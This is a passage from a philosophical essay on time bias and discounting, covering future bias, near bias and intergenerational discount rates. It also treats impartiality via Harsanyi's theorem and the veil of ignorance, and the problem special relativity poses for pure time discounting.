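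Most people share the patient's hope, and many philosophers think it is obviously rational. Phillips (2021) explains in *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable* that this is awkward for anyone who condemns near bias. If near bias is irrational because the timing of an experience doesn't affect its value, then whether an experience is past shouldn't matter either.

The patient may not have a preference at all. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in his blog post *Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007), finds it hard to see what such a preference amounts to beyond relief, since nobody can choose between a past pain and a future one. But people have many preferences about things they can't change; Dougherty, for example, prefers that the First World War had not happened.

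Others say we can rationally care less about the past because we can't affect it. Parfit replies, and Phillips agrees, that we often can't affect the future either. If you couldn't avoid being tortured this afternoon, you would still mind it more than torture that was already over.

Future bias is also selective. Caspar Hare (2013), in *Time*, reports that he would want his own dental surgery to be in the past, but wouldn't care whether a football victory he dreaded had already happened. If his daughter were asleep in front of him, he would hope that she had a worse operation yesterday rather than a milder one later today. If she were at a remote retreat, he would hope for the milder one today. If past pain mattered less because it no longer exists, the daughter's distance from her father should make no difference. People also seem to be less future-biased about pleasures. Phillips cites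 a study in which people preferred ten bad experiences in the past to one in the future, but most didn't prefer one favourite meal in the future to ten in the past.

Future bias can affect what people do, even though nobody can move a pain into the past. Dougherty's example is Victoria, who counts five hours of past pain or pleasure as equal to one hour in the future. On Friday, she plans to spend an hour of Saturday either sunbathing or mowing the lawn. Sunbathing is worth 10 units to her. Mowing is worth −10, but the tidy lawn is worth 15, for a total of 5, so she decides to sunbathe. By Saturday evening, the past sunbathing is worth only 2, while past mowing would count for only −2, for a total of 13 with the tidy lawn. She now wishes she had mown the lawn, although she has learned nothing new and values a tidy lawn as much as before.

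### The pain pump

Dougherty's *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (2011) describes a case in which future bias does more than cause regret. A patient is equally likely to get either of two courses of surgery and, because of amnesia, won't remember on Wednesday whether she had an operation on Tuesday. She is averse to risk, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes. The hospital offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, both of which affect only Thursday's pain.

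| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on Tuesday | 4 hours | none |
| Pain on Thursday | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Effect of Monday's pill | 29 minutes less | 31 minutes more |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Effect of both pills | 1 minute more | 1 minute more |

On Monday, all the pain is in the future, so she compares five hours with three. The pill changes these to 4 hours 31 minutes and 3 hours 31 minutes. She takes it because it halves the gap, though it adds one minute of pain on average.

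If she ignores past pain altogether, Tuesday's pain no longer matters to her on Wednesday. She now faces either 31 minutes or 3 hours 31 minutes of pain. The new pill changes these to 1 hour 1 minute and 3 hours 1 minute, which narrows the gap from three hours to two without changing the average, so she takes it too. Whichever course she is on, she suffers an extra minute of pain with no benefit. A time-neutral patient would refuse Wednesday's pill, because she would still count Tuesday's four hours and the pill would widen the gap between the possible totals.

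A patient who didn't mind risk would have refused Monday's pill, so the argument counts against future bias only if risk aversion is rational. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* accepts that it is irrational to combine future bias with strong risk aversion, but that doesn't tell us which to give up. Dougherty considers four responses: accept that a rational person can be a pain pump, forbid only the combination, forbid this kind of risk aversion, or forbid future bias. Forbidding the risk aversion would make it irrational to buy fire insurance from a company that expects to profit from it. Dougherty somewhat hesitantly chooses to forbid future bias.

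But the patient's Monday self and Wednesday self are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Dougherty notes. When Ann and Ben end up in this position, we say that they couldn't coordinate, not that their preferences are irrational. Dougherty replies that the patient is one agent who endorses both rankings, and that one agent ought to act as a unit over time. This is plausible, but it assumes that a person's choices at different times should be coordinated in a way that separate people's choices need not be.

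Phillips argues that the patient's preference is neither rational nor irrational, so a time neutralist can condemn near bias without condemning him. To assess a preference between two experiences, we must be able to compare them accurately. To know how bad the long operation was, the patient has to imagine it from the inside, as happening now. To have a future-biased preference, he also has to represent it as over. Phillips thinks no coherent representation can do both. Imagining only waking up afterwards leaves out the pain, and comparing the two lives from no particular moment leaves out the fact that one pain is past.

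The patient could surely imagine what the operation was like and then note that it is over. She would then be representing the pain as having *been* present, which doesn't conflict with its being past. Future pains seem to raise the same difficulty, since we also imagine them as if they were happening. Phillips thinks near bias avoids this difficulty because we can identify it from people's choices, without asking what they imagine. But Dougherty's patient also shows her future bias in a choice, when she takes Wednesday's pill.

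### Indifference to Tuesdays

Few people sympathise with Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who prefers agony next Tuesday to mild pain on any other day. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the passage in which Parfit calls this indifference "a bare fact". The man has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. If he is irrational anyway, a desire can be irrational without resting on a false belief, and the same criticism may apply to near bias, the tendency to care more about the near future than the distant future.

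Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) denies that the man who is indifferent to his future Tuesdays is clearly irrational. Street distinguishes two ways of imagining him. Chappell sets out Street's argument in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

If he is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, he will start to care about Tuesday when it arrives and reverse the plans he made on Monday. We can explain what is wrong with this reversal without criticising indifference to Tuesdays as such.

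Alternatively, he may be indifferent to Tuesday's pain at all times, including on Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some strange evolutionary history made him this way. When he is in pain on a Tuesday, he stays calm, much as a monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. His preferences are consistent with each other, and he never reverses them later. Street thinks that once we picture him in detail, he seems strange but not obviously irrational.

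Chappell objects that Indy may not care about the day at all. If we locked him in a dungeon with no calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. He would then be avoiding suffering like anyone else, and would happen to suffer less on Tuesdays. Chappell says that to test indifference to Tuesdays, we need a man whose pain feels the same every day and who discounts it because it falls on a Tuesday.

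Suppose we offer Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, a machine will make him believe it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself and feels the suffering in full. If he chooses Wednesday, he is sane but not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man seemed.

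Chappell's version removes the complications, but we must still rely on intuition to judge whether the man who chooses Tuesday is irrational. He knows every relevant fact, doesn't contradict himself, and need not reverse his choice later. Anyone who calls him irrational must hold that fully understanding what pain is like gives him a reason to avoid it on every day of the week. Someone who rejects this will probably agree with Street that he is merely very odd. Even if he is irrational, a defender of near bias can point out that nearness is a relation between an experience and the person choosing, while "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar.

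### From "why now?" to "why me?"

Sidgwick's question to the egoist moves the argument from times to persons. If Ann prefers her own small pleasure to Ben's large one, "because it's mine" may be no better an answer than "because it's now". The argument treats times and persons as parallel:

1. Ann's pain is as bad tomorrow as it is today, so it is arbitrary for her to care less about it merely because of when it occurs.
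2. Pain is as bad for Ben as it is for Ann, and she is one person among many just as today is one day among many.
3. So it is arbitrary for her to care less about pain merely because of who has it.

Nagel developed the parallel between times and persons in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). In his view, someone who acts only on today's reasons fails to see the present as one stage of a life whose other stages are equally real. Such a person sees no reason to prepare for tomorrow, or to regret today's neglect when tomorrow comes. Nagel thought that someone who recognises only their own reasons similarly fails to see themselves as one person among others who are equally real.

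The usual reply appeals to the separateness of persons. If Ann gives up 3 points today to gain 5 tomorrow, she ends up 2 points ahead. If she gives up 3 points so that Ben can gain 5, the total also rises by 2, but Ann is 3 points worse off and nothing compensates her. Sidgwick himself regarded the distinction between individuals as fundamental, and he never found a way to prove the egoist wrong.

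This reply assumes that the person is the right unit for counting gains and losses. When Ann saves for tomorrow, today's Ann gives up money and gets nothing back. We say that Ann has gained because we add her days together, which someone who cares only about today refuses to do. Sidgwick also raised this problem, asking why, if a self is only a series of connected experiences, as Hume thought, one part of the series should care more about other parts of the same series than about parts of somebody else's.

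One could answer that the parts of a life are connected, by memory and character for example, while two people usually aren't. But these connections fade over time. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, thinks the best justification of discounting is roughly that you may care less about the distant future because less of you will be around then. The standard version of this justification gives weight both to direct connections, such as shared memories, and to continuity, the unbroken chain of such connections. Ahmed argues that this version justifies only a kind of discounting that others can exploit.

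Caring less about later times can lead an agent to reverse her preferences. Suppose half of Ann's concern for her later self depends on continuity and never fades, while the other half depends on direct connections and halves every decade. Her weights for now and for one, two and three decades ahead are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. She prefers 12 points in three decades (worth 6.75) to 10 points in two (worth 6.25). Two decades later, the 10 points are immediate and the 12 points, still a decade away, are worth only 9, so she prefers the 10.

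Parfit turned the parallel between times and persons against the self-interest theory, which gives each person the aim of making their own life go as well as possible. The theory is neutral between times but partial between persons. A utilitarian can argue that if the fact that a benefit comes now is no reason to favor it, the fact that it is mine is no reason either. Someone who thinks we should pursue only our present aims can argue that if the fact that it is mine is a reason, the fact that it comes now can be one too. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, describes Parfit as using near bias to show that the theory gives rational importance to some types of relation and not to others. Adams finds this much less persuasive than Parfit's other objections to the theory. A theory can treat two relations differently without contradiction, as long as its defenders can say what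 the difference is.

Ann can make her treatment of times and persons symmetrical either by caring as much about Ben as about herself, or by caring as little about tomorrow as she does about Ben. Someone who cares only about herself today already treats times and persons alike, so only a direct argument that "now" is a bad reason for caring more can persuade her.

### Later generations

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much a society should save for its future. Economists use a formula based on his work:

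r = δ + ηg

Here r is the lowest yearly return that makes an investment worth the sacrifice today, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is the rate of pure time preference. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, then r is 2% even when δ is zero, because an extra dollar benefits people less when they are richer. So someone who is neutral between generations can still discount future money.

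Ramsey thought δ, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero. He called discounting later well-being "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, suspect this wasn't his personal view. Ramsey wrote elsewhere that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, and that the distant end of all life had a present value of almost nothing.

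Ramsey assumed that extra consumption eventually stops making people any happier, so a time-neutral society should save less and less as it approaches that point. Without this assumption, such a society might seem bound to invest everything and put off enjoying it for ever. Greene would allow a very slight near bias to a being that lives for ever, so that it doesn't postpone its pleasures endlessly.

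Small differences in δ have large effects. The economist Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the risk of human extinction, while William Nordhaus used 1.5%. Well-being two centuries from now has about 82% of the weight of well-being today at Stern's rate, and about 5% at Nordhaus's.

Simon Caney defends a zero rate of pure time preference by arguing that living later makes nobody less deserving and nobody's needs less pressing. Andreas Mogensen replies in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that we can justifiably care more about some people without thinking others have a lower moral status. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think everybody should. Similarly, the next generation are our children and the one after that are our grandchildren, and people can justifiably care less about more distant relatives.

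Parfit had considered this idea and rejected it as a basis for the usual discount rate. He thought that special relationships make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm, and that a discount rate based on them would have to fall over time, presumably because there is little kinship left to lose after many generations. Mogensen finds neither objection convincing. He answers the first by saying that it seems worse to divert a runaway trolley towards your own child than towards a stranger, even to save five people.

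Kinship seems to give nobody a reason to care less about unrelated people because they live later. Mogensen responds by asking what humanity as a whole owes to its descendants. From that point of view, as Beard and Kaczmarek quote him, "there are no strangers, present or future". But he also says that distance in the family tree is what ultimately matters, and that time is only a rough guide to it. His defence therefore does not weaken the argument from arbitrariness, because it gives us an agent-relative reason to favour earlier generations without making timing itself a reason.

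*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) defends giving weight to temporal distance itself. In its main example, a woman trapped in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people think she should save the 5,000. Lloyd concludes that nearness in time always strengthens the duty to save, and sometimes requires us to save the smaller number.

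Surveys give this some support. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd discusses, the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a century from now to be as good as one that saved 100 lives this year. That is a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. But 64% also said that a death from pollution next year was as bad as one a hundred years from now. Lloyd replies that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent one of them. Frederick worried that some respondents doubted whether the distant lives would be saved. The same doubt could explain the reaction to the bunker. If there is more than a one-in-six chance that something else will stop the larger missile during those seventy years, disarming the smaller one saves more lives on average.

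Lloyd explains how distance in time could matter by comparing it with family, friendship and shared nationality, which many philosophers think strengthen our duties without making anyone else less valuable. The comparison shows that a relation can have this effect. But friends share a history and care about each other, while the woman in the bunker has no connection with the people of either town except that one town's danger is closer in time. Someone who finds nearness arbitrary in the cookie case will probably find it arbitrary here too.

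Lloyd also thinks that the weight we give to later people should level off above zero, so that nobody's life counts for almost nothing. Ann's concern for her later selves followed the same pattern when she switched from 12 points to 10. If a government discounts this way, always measuring from its own present, it may plan to save the larger of two groups in the distant future but, as the time approaches, prefer to save the smaller group, which is in danger sooner. Lloyd defends the view against this objection, but the view still implies that which group a government ought to save can depend on the year it decides.

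## Impartiality between persons

Suppose Sidgwick's comparison between times and persons persuades Ann to stop giving her own well-being extra weight. She must still choose among many impartial goals.

### What anonymity rules out

Economists call the requirement Ann has accepted anonymity: swapping who gets what leaves an outcome exactly as good. For a finite population of n people, we can write an outcome as a list of welfare levels (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ). Anonymity then requires every reordering of the list to be exactly as good as the original. (With infinitely many people, the axiom can clash with the Pareto principle.)

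We can count the rankings that remain in a very small world, where Ann and Ben can each have a welfare of 0, 1 or 2. There are 7,087,261 ways to rank the nine possible outcomes if we allow ties. Anonymity makes (0, 1) exactly as good as (1, 0), (0, 2) as good as (2, 0), and (1, 2) as good as (2, 1), which leaves 4,683 rankings. Some of these still rank (0, 0) as the best outcome. The Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one, removes all but three. These differ only in whether one unit each is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as two units for one person and none for the other.

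More levels of welfare leave more room for disagreement. For example, in outcome A, one person has a welfare of 9 and the other has 1. In outcome B, both have 4.

| Rule | A (9 and 1) | B (4 and 4) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the levels | 10 | 8 | A |
| Multiply the levels | 9 | 16 | B |
| Take the lowest level | 1 | 4 | B |

All three rules give A the same score whether Ann or Ben has the 9. The Pareto principle doesn't rank the two outcomes, because each is better for one person and worse for the other.

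### What picks out one rule

To get from anonymity to one of these rules, Ann needs a view about which changes in welfare matter. Suppose she thinks that only the size of people's gains and losses matters, not the level they start from. Then she can add any amount to Ann's welfare in both outcomes, and a different amount to Ben's, without changing the ranking. This forces her to treat (9, 1) as exactly as good as (5, 5):

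1. Suppose (9, 1) were better than (5, 5).
2. Take 4 from Ann and give 4 to Ben in both outcomes. Then (5, 5) is better than (1, 9).
3. By anonymity, (1, 9) is exactly as good as (9, 1), so (5, 5) is better than (9, 1), which contradicts step 1.

The same steps show that (5, 5) can't be better than (9, 1) either. Since (5, 5) is better than (4, 4) for both people, A is better than B, as the sum implies.

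Now suppose that only proportional changes matter, so Ann can multiply each person's welfare by a positive number without changing the ranking. If she divides her own welfare by 3 and multiplies Ben's by 3, (9, 1) becomes (3, 3) and (3, 3) becomes (1, 9). By the same argument, (9, 1) is exactly as good as (3, 3), which is worse than (4, 4). So B is better, as the product implies.

The worst-off rule instead needs the premise that a gain to the worse-off person outweighs any loss to the better-off person, as long as the better-off person doesn't end up below the other. Ben's rise from 1 to 4 then justifies Ann's fall from 9 to 4. Taken literally, the rule treats (9, 1) and (8, 1) as equally good, which violates the Pareto principle. Its defenders therefore usually break ties by comparing the next-lowest levels.

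Convexity is a milder premise that all three rules in the table satisfy, so it leaves the choice between them open. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) calls a preference convex if, whenever x is at least as good as y, any mixture of the two is at least as good as y. An anonymous ranking treats (9, 1) and (1, 9) as equally good, so if it is also convex, it must rank (5, 5) at least as high as either. This excludes the rule of raising the highest level, even though that rule is also anonymous.

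### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi thought he could establish the sum by considering risk. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, didn't assume that only gains and losses matter. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the premises of his aggregation theorem, which concern lotteries over outcomes:

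1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for someone and worse for no one, it is better overall.

It follows that overall goodness is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights.

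*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a proof that starts from lotteries between which everyone is indifferent. A small case shows the idea. Suppose Ann and Ben each get a utility of 1 from having a loaf and 0 from having none, and consider two coin tosses:

- heads, only Ann gets a loaf; tails, only Ben does;
- heads, both get a loaf; tails, neither does.

Either way, each of them has an even chance of a loaf, so the tosses are equally good for both people and therefore equally good overall. If U measures overall goodness, and we set U(neither) to 0, then

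½·U(only Ann) + ½·U(only Ben) = ½·U(both)

and so U(both) = U(only Ann) + U(only Ben). The same reasoning extends to other utilities. If Ann has a and Ben has b, overall goodness is p·a + r·b, where p is U(only Ann) and r is U(only Ben). The Pareto condition makes both weights positive. Anonymity makes "only Ann" exactly as good as "only Ben", so p = r. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds this requirement to Harsanyi's premises in its general form, as invariance under every reordering of the people.

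*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that slight violations of the theorem's Pareto condition still produce something close to a weighted sum. But *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails if people use their own subjective probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben bet a loaf on a football match, and each is confident of winning. Both expect to gain, so the bet counts as an improvement under the Pareto condition, even though it can only move a loaf from one to the other.

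People who value equality have a reason to reject the Pareto condition even when everyone agrees about the probabilities. A coin toss that gives a loaf to either Ann or Ben always ends in inequality, while one that gives a loaf to both or neither never does. An egalitarian may think the second toss better overall, although it is no better for Ann or for Ben. Greaves counts this as a principled objection. It applies to the step where the proof equates the two tosses, so the theorem gives a committed egalitarian little reason to change her mind.

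### Tossing a coin for the loaf

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that overall goodness obeys expected utility theory. Suppose we have one indivisible loaf. We can give it to Ann, or toss a fair coin to decide whether Ann or Ben gets it. By anonymity, the outcome is equally good whichever of them gets the loaf. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing the coin is exactly as good as giving the loaf to Ann. But many people think the toss is better, because it gives Ben a chance.

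A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the coin toss doesn't feed any more people. It is also unclear what to do once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, because we can either give her the loaf or toss again, which looks like the choice we started with. If tossing was better then, it seems to be better now and after every later toss, so nobody would ever get the loaf.

Diamond's supporters will say that the situation has changed because Ben has already had his chance. That seems right, but it makes "Ann gets the loaf after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the loaf because we picked her" different outcomes, and expected utility theory allows us to prefer one to the other. We can therefore keep the premise, but as with the birthday champagne, it then rules out much less.

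Some philosophers go further than Diamond and would toss a coin to decide whether a lifeboat should save five people or one. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of public attitudes to rationing, the overwhelming majority of respondents chose to send the boat to the five. Someone can agree with the majority and still accept Diamond's objection, since he compared equally good outcomes.

### A sum of what?

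Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that even if Harsanyi's premises are true, he didn't prove utilitarianism. He added up numbers derived from how people rank lotteries, and these might not be proportional to well-being, which is what utilitarians add up.

Suppose the utility of a welfare level is its square root. Then A and B are equally good, because √9 + √1 = 4 and √4 + √4 = 4. If utility is the logarithm of welfare, B is better, because log 9 + log 1 = log 9, while log 4 + log 4 = log 16. Adding the logarithms of welfare levels ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the levels, so Harsanyi's theorem would support the product rule for welfare in this case.

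Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to choose policies exactly as a utilitarian would while refusing to call people's utilities their welfare, and he dismissed this as a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he was roughly right. In her view, talk of well-being before decision theory settled which lives were better but not how to measure the differences between them. She compares this with asking whether one cubic package is "twice as big" as another, which could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Harsanyi was entitled to choose a precise meaning. A scale based on some physical feature of pleasure might be just as precise, but it would not necessarily reflect how much a difference matters to anyone.

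This dispute doesn't affect which outcome we must choose under Harsanyi's premises. Once we know how the lotteries rank for each person and what the weights are, the choice is the same whether we describe it as adding up well-being or as favouring the worse off.

Greaves concedes that Harsanyi established only a *weighted* sum of people's utilities. We work out Ann's utilities from her preferences between lotteries and Ben's from his, so nothing makes one unit of hers equal to one unit of his. If we multiply all her utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the ranking stays the same. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until we have some other way to compare Ann's gains with Ben's. Anonymity needs such a comparison too, because we can't swap two people's welfare levels unless the levels are on one scale.

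### Behind the veil

In his other argument, Harsanyi imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being each person. Persson borrowed this device to repair Hare's argument. The observer follows expected utility theory, and when she imagines being Ann for certain, she ranks lotteries by how good they are for Ann. Harsanyi concluded that she would choose the outcome with the highest average utility. If utility and welfare coincide, A gives her an expected utility of (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and B gives her 4, so she chooses A.

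In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of justice for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. He argued that they would use the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst result is best. Under that rule, they would choose B.

Swapping Ann and Ben changes neither answer. The different answers come from different attitudes to risk:

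| How the chooser values an uncertain position | A (9 or 1) | B (4 for certain) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 5 | 4 | A |
| Average of the square roots | 2 | 2 | Either |
| Average of the (natural) logarithms | 1.10 | 1.39 | B |
| Worst case | 1 | 4 | B |

Rawls's maximin rule has extreme consequences. It ranks (4, 4) above a society in which one person has 3.99 and the other has a million. Anyone who followed it in daily life would never cross a road to buy bread, because the worst possible result is being run over. But maximizing the average also has uncomfortable consequences, since it ranks (100, 0) above (49, 49). Rawls proposed maximin for a one-time choice of the basic institutions people will live under, made when they have no basis for assigning probabilities.

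### Where the equal chances come from

Expected utility theory doesn't by itself require an observer to weight people equally. If she has a 90% chance of being Ann and a 10% chance of being Ben, she can follow the theory and give Ann nine times as much weight as Ben. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi says that the arithmetical mean of people's utilities follows "without any additional ethical postulates". The mean does follow if the observer has an equal chance of being each person, but we still need a reason for making the chances equal.

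One possible reason is the principle of indifference, which is the rule that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when you have no more reason to expect one than another. De Cooman and Miranda think that anyone who applies this principle, which goes back to Laplace, confuses knowing nothing about a coin with knowing that it is fair. They note that John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its modern name, suggested using it only when there is some positive reason to, not in complete ignorance.

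Harsanyi's observer knows that her lottery is fair because he stipulates it. People behind Rawls's veil have no such knowledge. De Cooman and Miranda model a completely ignorant person as someone who accepts only gambles that can't lose. She wouldn't exchange B for A, because she might turn out to be Ben and lose 3, or A for B, because she might turn out to be Ann and lose 5. Ignorance therefore leaves her undecided, and she chooses B only if she also judges options by their worst case.

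The principle of indifference also gives different answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose Ann is a farmer, and Ben and Carl are fishermen. One policy gives the farmer 9 and each fisherman 1, and another gives everyone 4.

- If the observer asks *which person* she will be, she gives each of the three a probability of one third. The unequal policy is then worth (9 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 3.7 to her, and she chooses 4 for everyone.
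- If she asks *which occupation* she will have, she gives each of the two a probability of one half. The unequal policy is then worth (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and she chooses it.

Ann is equally ignorant whether she counts persons or days of life. If she counted days, someone who lived three times as long as Ben would get three times his weight. The natural reason for counting persons is that each person matters equally. This is a good reason, but it is a moral one, and Ann would have to accept it *before* she set up the lottery. The equal chances therefore reflect her impartiality and don't give her an independent argument for it.

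The thought experiment also gives no reason why its result should bind Ann once she knows who she is. A selfish observer chooses impartially only because she might be Ben. Ann can agree that she would have chosen B from behind Rawls's veil and still prefer the 9 she would get in A.

### What people judge after imagining the veil

People seem to carry some of this reasoning into later moral judgments. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants. Participants in the veil condition first said what they would want in a dilemma if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. They then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma.

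*How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes two of the dilemmas. In one, a hospital can save nine earthquake victims by taking one patient off oxygen. Half the participants first did the veil exercise, imagining a one-in-ten chance of being the patient and a nine-in-ten chance of being a victim. They were significantly more likely than the others to say they would take the patient off oxygen, and they thought it more moral. In the other dilemma, participants could send $200 to an American charity, which would cure one person of blindness, or to an Indian charity, which would cure two. The researchers picked one participant at random and carried out that person's decision. People who had done the veil exercise chose the Indian charity much more often.

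Huang and colleagues also tested whether any exercise with probabilities would have had this effect. They asked 735 people about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some participants imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten people, while others imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but those who had imagined equal chances later gave more utilitarian answers. The researchers conclude that impartial thinking caused the shift.

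Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take these findings as further support for consequentialist ethics. But the exercise gave participants an equal chance of being each person affected, as in Harsanyi's argument, and even a selfish person would then choose the option that gives her the best chance of living. The hospital and charity cases also can't distinguish utilitarianism from priority to the worst off. Someone dies or stays blind whatever the participants choose, so the worst-off person fares equally badly under both options. If we break the tie by comparing the next worst off, priority to the worst off also favours saving nine people and curing two.

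*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose whether an AI system should give priority to the worst off or maximise the total benefit. Dolan (2023) reports in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”* that people behind the veil tended to prefer helping the least advantaged. It seems the veil can push people towards either Harsanyi's answer or Rawls's, depending on their options and what they know about their chances.

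Willingness to sacrifice one person to save several is also a doubtful measure of impartiality. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people who were more willing to do this didn't have more impartial views about helping strangers or making sacrifices of their own. The charity experiment avoids this problem because participants chose between helping a fellow American and helping more people abroad. But the $200 wasn't theirs, so they became more impartial about other people's interests without giving up anything of their own, whereas Ann would have to give up her own loaf.

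## Reference frames and infinite worlds

Ann could weigh everyone's well-being equally and still discount it by date. But according to special relativity, a distant event has no single correct date, so it isn't clear which date she should use.

### Dates depend on motion

Suppose event B happens 1 year after event A and 4 light-years away, as measured by someone at rest relative to both places. A traveller moves from A's location towards B's at a speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light. For the traveller, the time from A to B is

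t′ = (t − vx)/√(1 − v²)

where t is the 1 year and x is the 4 light-years. At 0.6 of the speed of light, this comes to (1 − 0.6 × 4)/0.8 = −1.75, so B happens 1.75 years *before* A. At a quarter of the speed of light, A and B happen at the same time. No experiment could show that one of these observers is really at rest and the others are moving, so none of them is mistaken.

Suppose Ann has to choose between two equally large benefits, A and B. A would reach people on her own planet in 4 years, and B would reach people on a planet 4 light-years away in 5 years. As she chooses, Ben flies past her towards the distant planet at 0.6 times the speed of light. Ann and Ben both discount well-being by 5% a year.

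| | Delay before A | Weight of A | Delay before B | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 years | 0.81 | 5 years | 0.77 |
| Ben | 5 years | 0.77 | 3.25 years | 0.85 |

Ann ranks A higher and Ben ranks B higher, although they are in the same place, know the same facts, care equally about everyone and discount at the same rate.

Observers disagree about the order of two events only if light couldn't get from one to the other in time. But Ann and Ben can disagree about whether a later benefit is worth the wait even when both benefits are on Ann's planet, because ten years there last 12.5 years for Ben. If the later benefit comes ten years after the first on Ann's clock and is 1.8 times as large, then after discounting, Ann thinks it is worth the wait (1.8 × 0.60 = 1.08) and Ben doesn't (1.8 × 0.53 = 0.95).

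On Earth, these differences are tiny. A passenger on an airliner and someone on the ground disagree by less than a ten-millionth of a second about when something happens on the other side of the world. So relativity makes no practical difference to climate policy, but it may still show that discounting is mistaken in principle. The argument runs as follows:

1. If one outcome is better than another, it is better no matter who is judging.
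2. A benefit is worth less merely because it comes later.
3. Observers in relative motion disagree about which of two benefits comes later, and none of them is mistaken.
4. So A is better than B, and B is better than A, which is impossible.

Most of the debate about this argument has taken place on internet forums, and the published treatments are short. Lloyd mentions the objection in a note but defers discussing it. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson discusses a related problem about infinite worlds at length and adds in a footnote that the problem also affects pure time discounting.

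In *Caring about the Distant Future*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2007) imagines astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return to Earth, hardly older, millions of years from now. He asks whether we should refuse them the fuel for a safe landing because the landing is so far in the future. Someone who discounts the future could reply that we should measure the delay by the ship's clock. According to a formula in Krugman's (2010) tongue-in-cheek paper *Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a voyage that lasts n years for people on the planets lasts only n√(1 − v²) years on board, where v is the ship's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The landing would then keep nearly all its weight, but the people waiting at the landing site would still count for almost nothing, although they are in the same place on the same day.

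### Ways out for the discounter

Ann and Ben could each use their own frame of reference, which means measuring times and distances as if they were at rest. Wilkinson considers it absurd that an outcome could become better because the person judging it speeds up. Even if Ann only gets up and walks towards the Andromeda galaxy, the date there shifts by about four days in her frame.

Wilkinson objects to the claim that *value* depends on speed, but a discounter doesn't have to make that claim. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that we can care less about later well-being because of our own position in time, without thinking that it is worth less. Lloyd's idea of a stronger duty to people nearer in time fits this pattern. If discounting is agent-relative in this way, Ann and Ben don't contradict each other, just as two parents don't when each puts their own child first.

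This answers the argument by giving up the idea that discounting describes which outcome is better. But it makes Ann's goals oddly unstable. She would pay a little to secure A, then board Ben's ship and pay a little more to switch to B, even though she had learned nothing new, no later date had arrived, and only her speed had changed. In general relativity, where gravity curves spacetime, she also has no single frame of this kind that extends to distant galaxies.

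The discounter could instead say that A is better than B only if observers at every speed agree. This avoids the contradiction, but the discounter can then rank very few outcomes. Saving a million lives next year wouldn't be better than saving one life today, because a fast enough traveller would measure that year as 270 years. If the value of a life falls by 5% each year, the million lives would then count for less than one.

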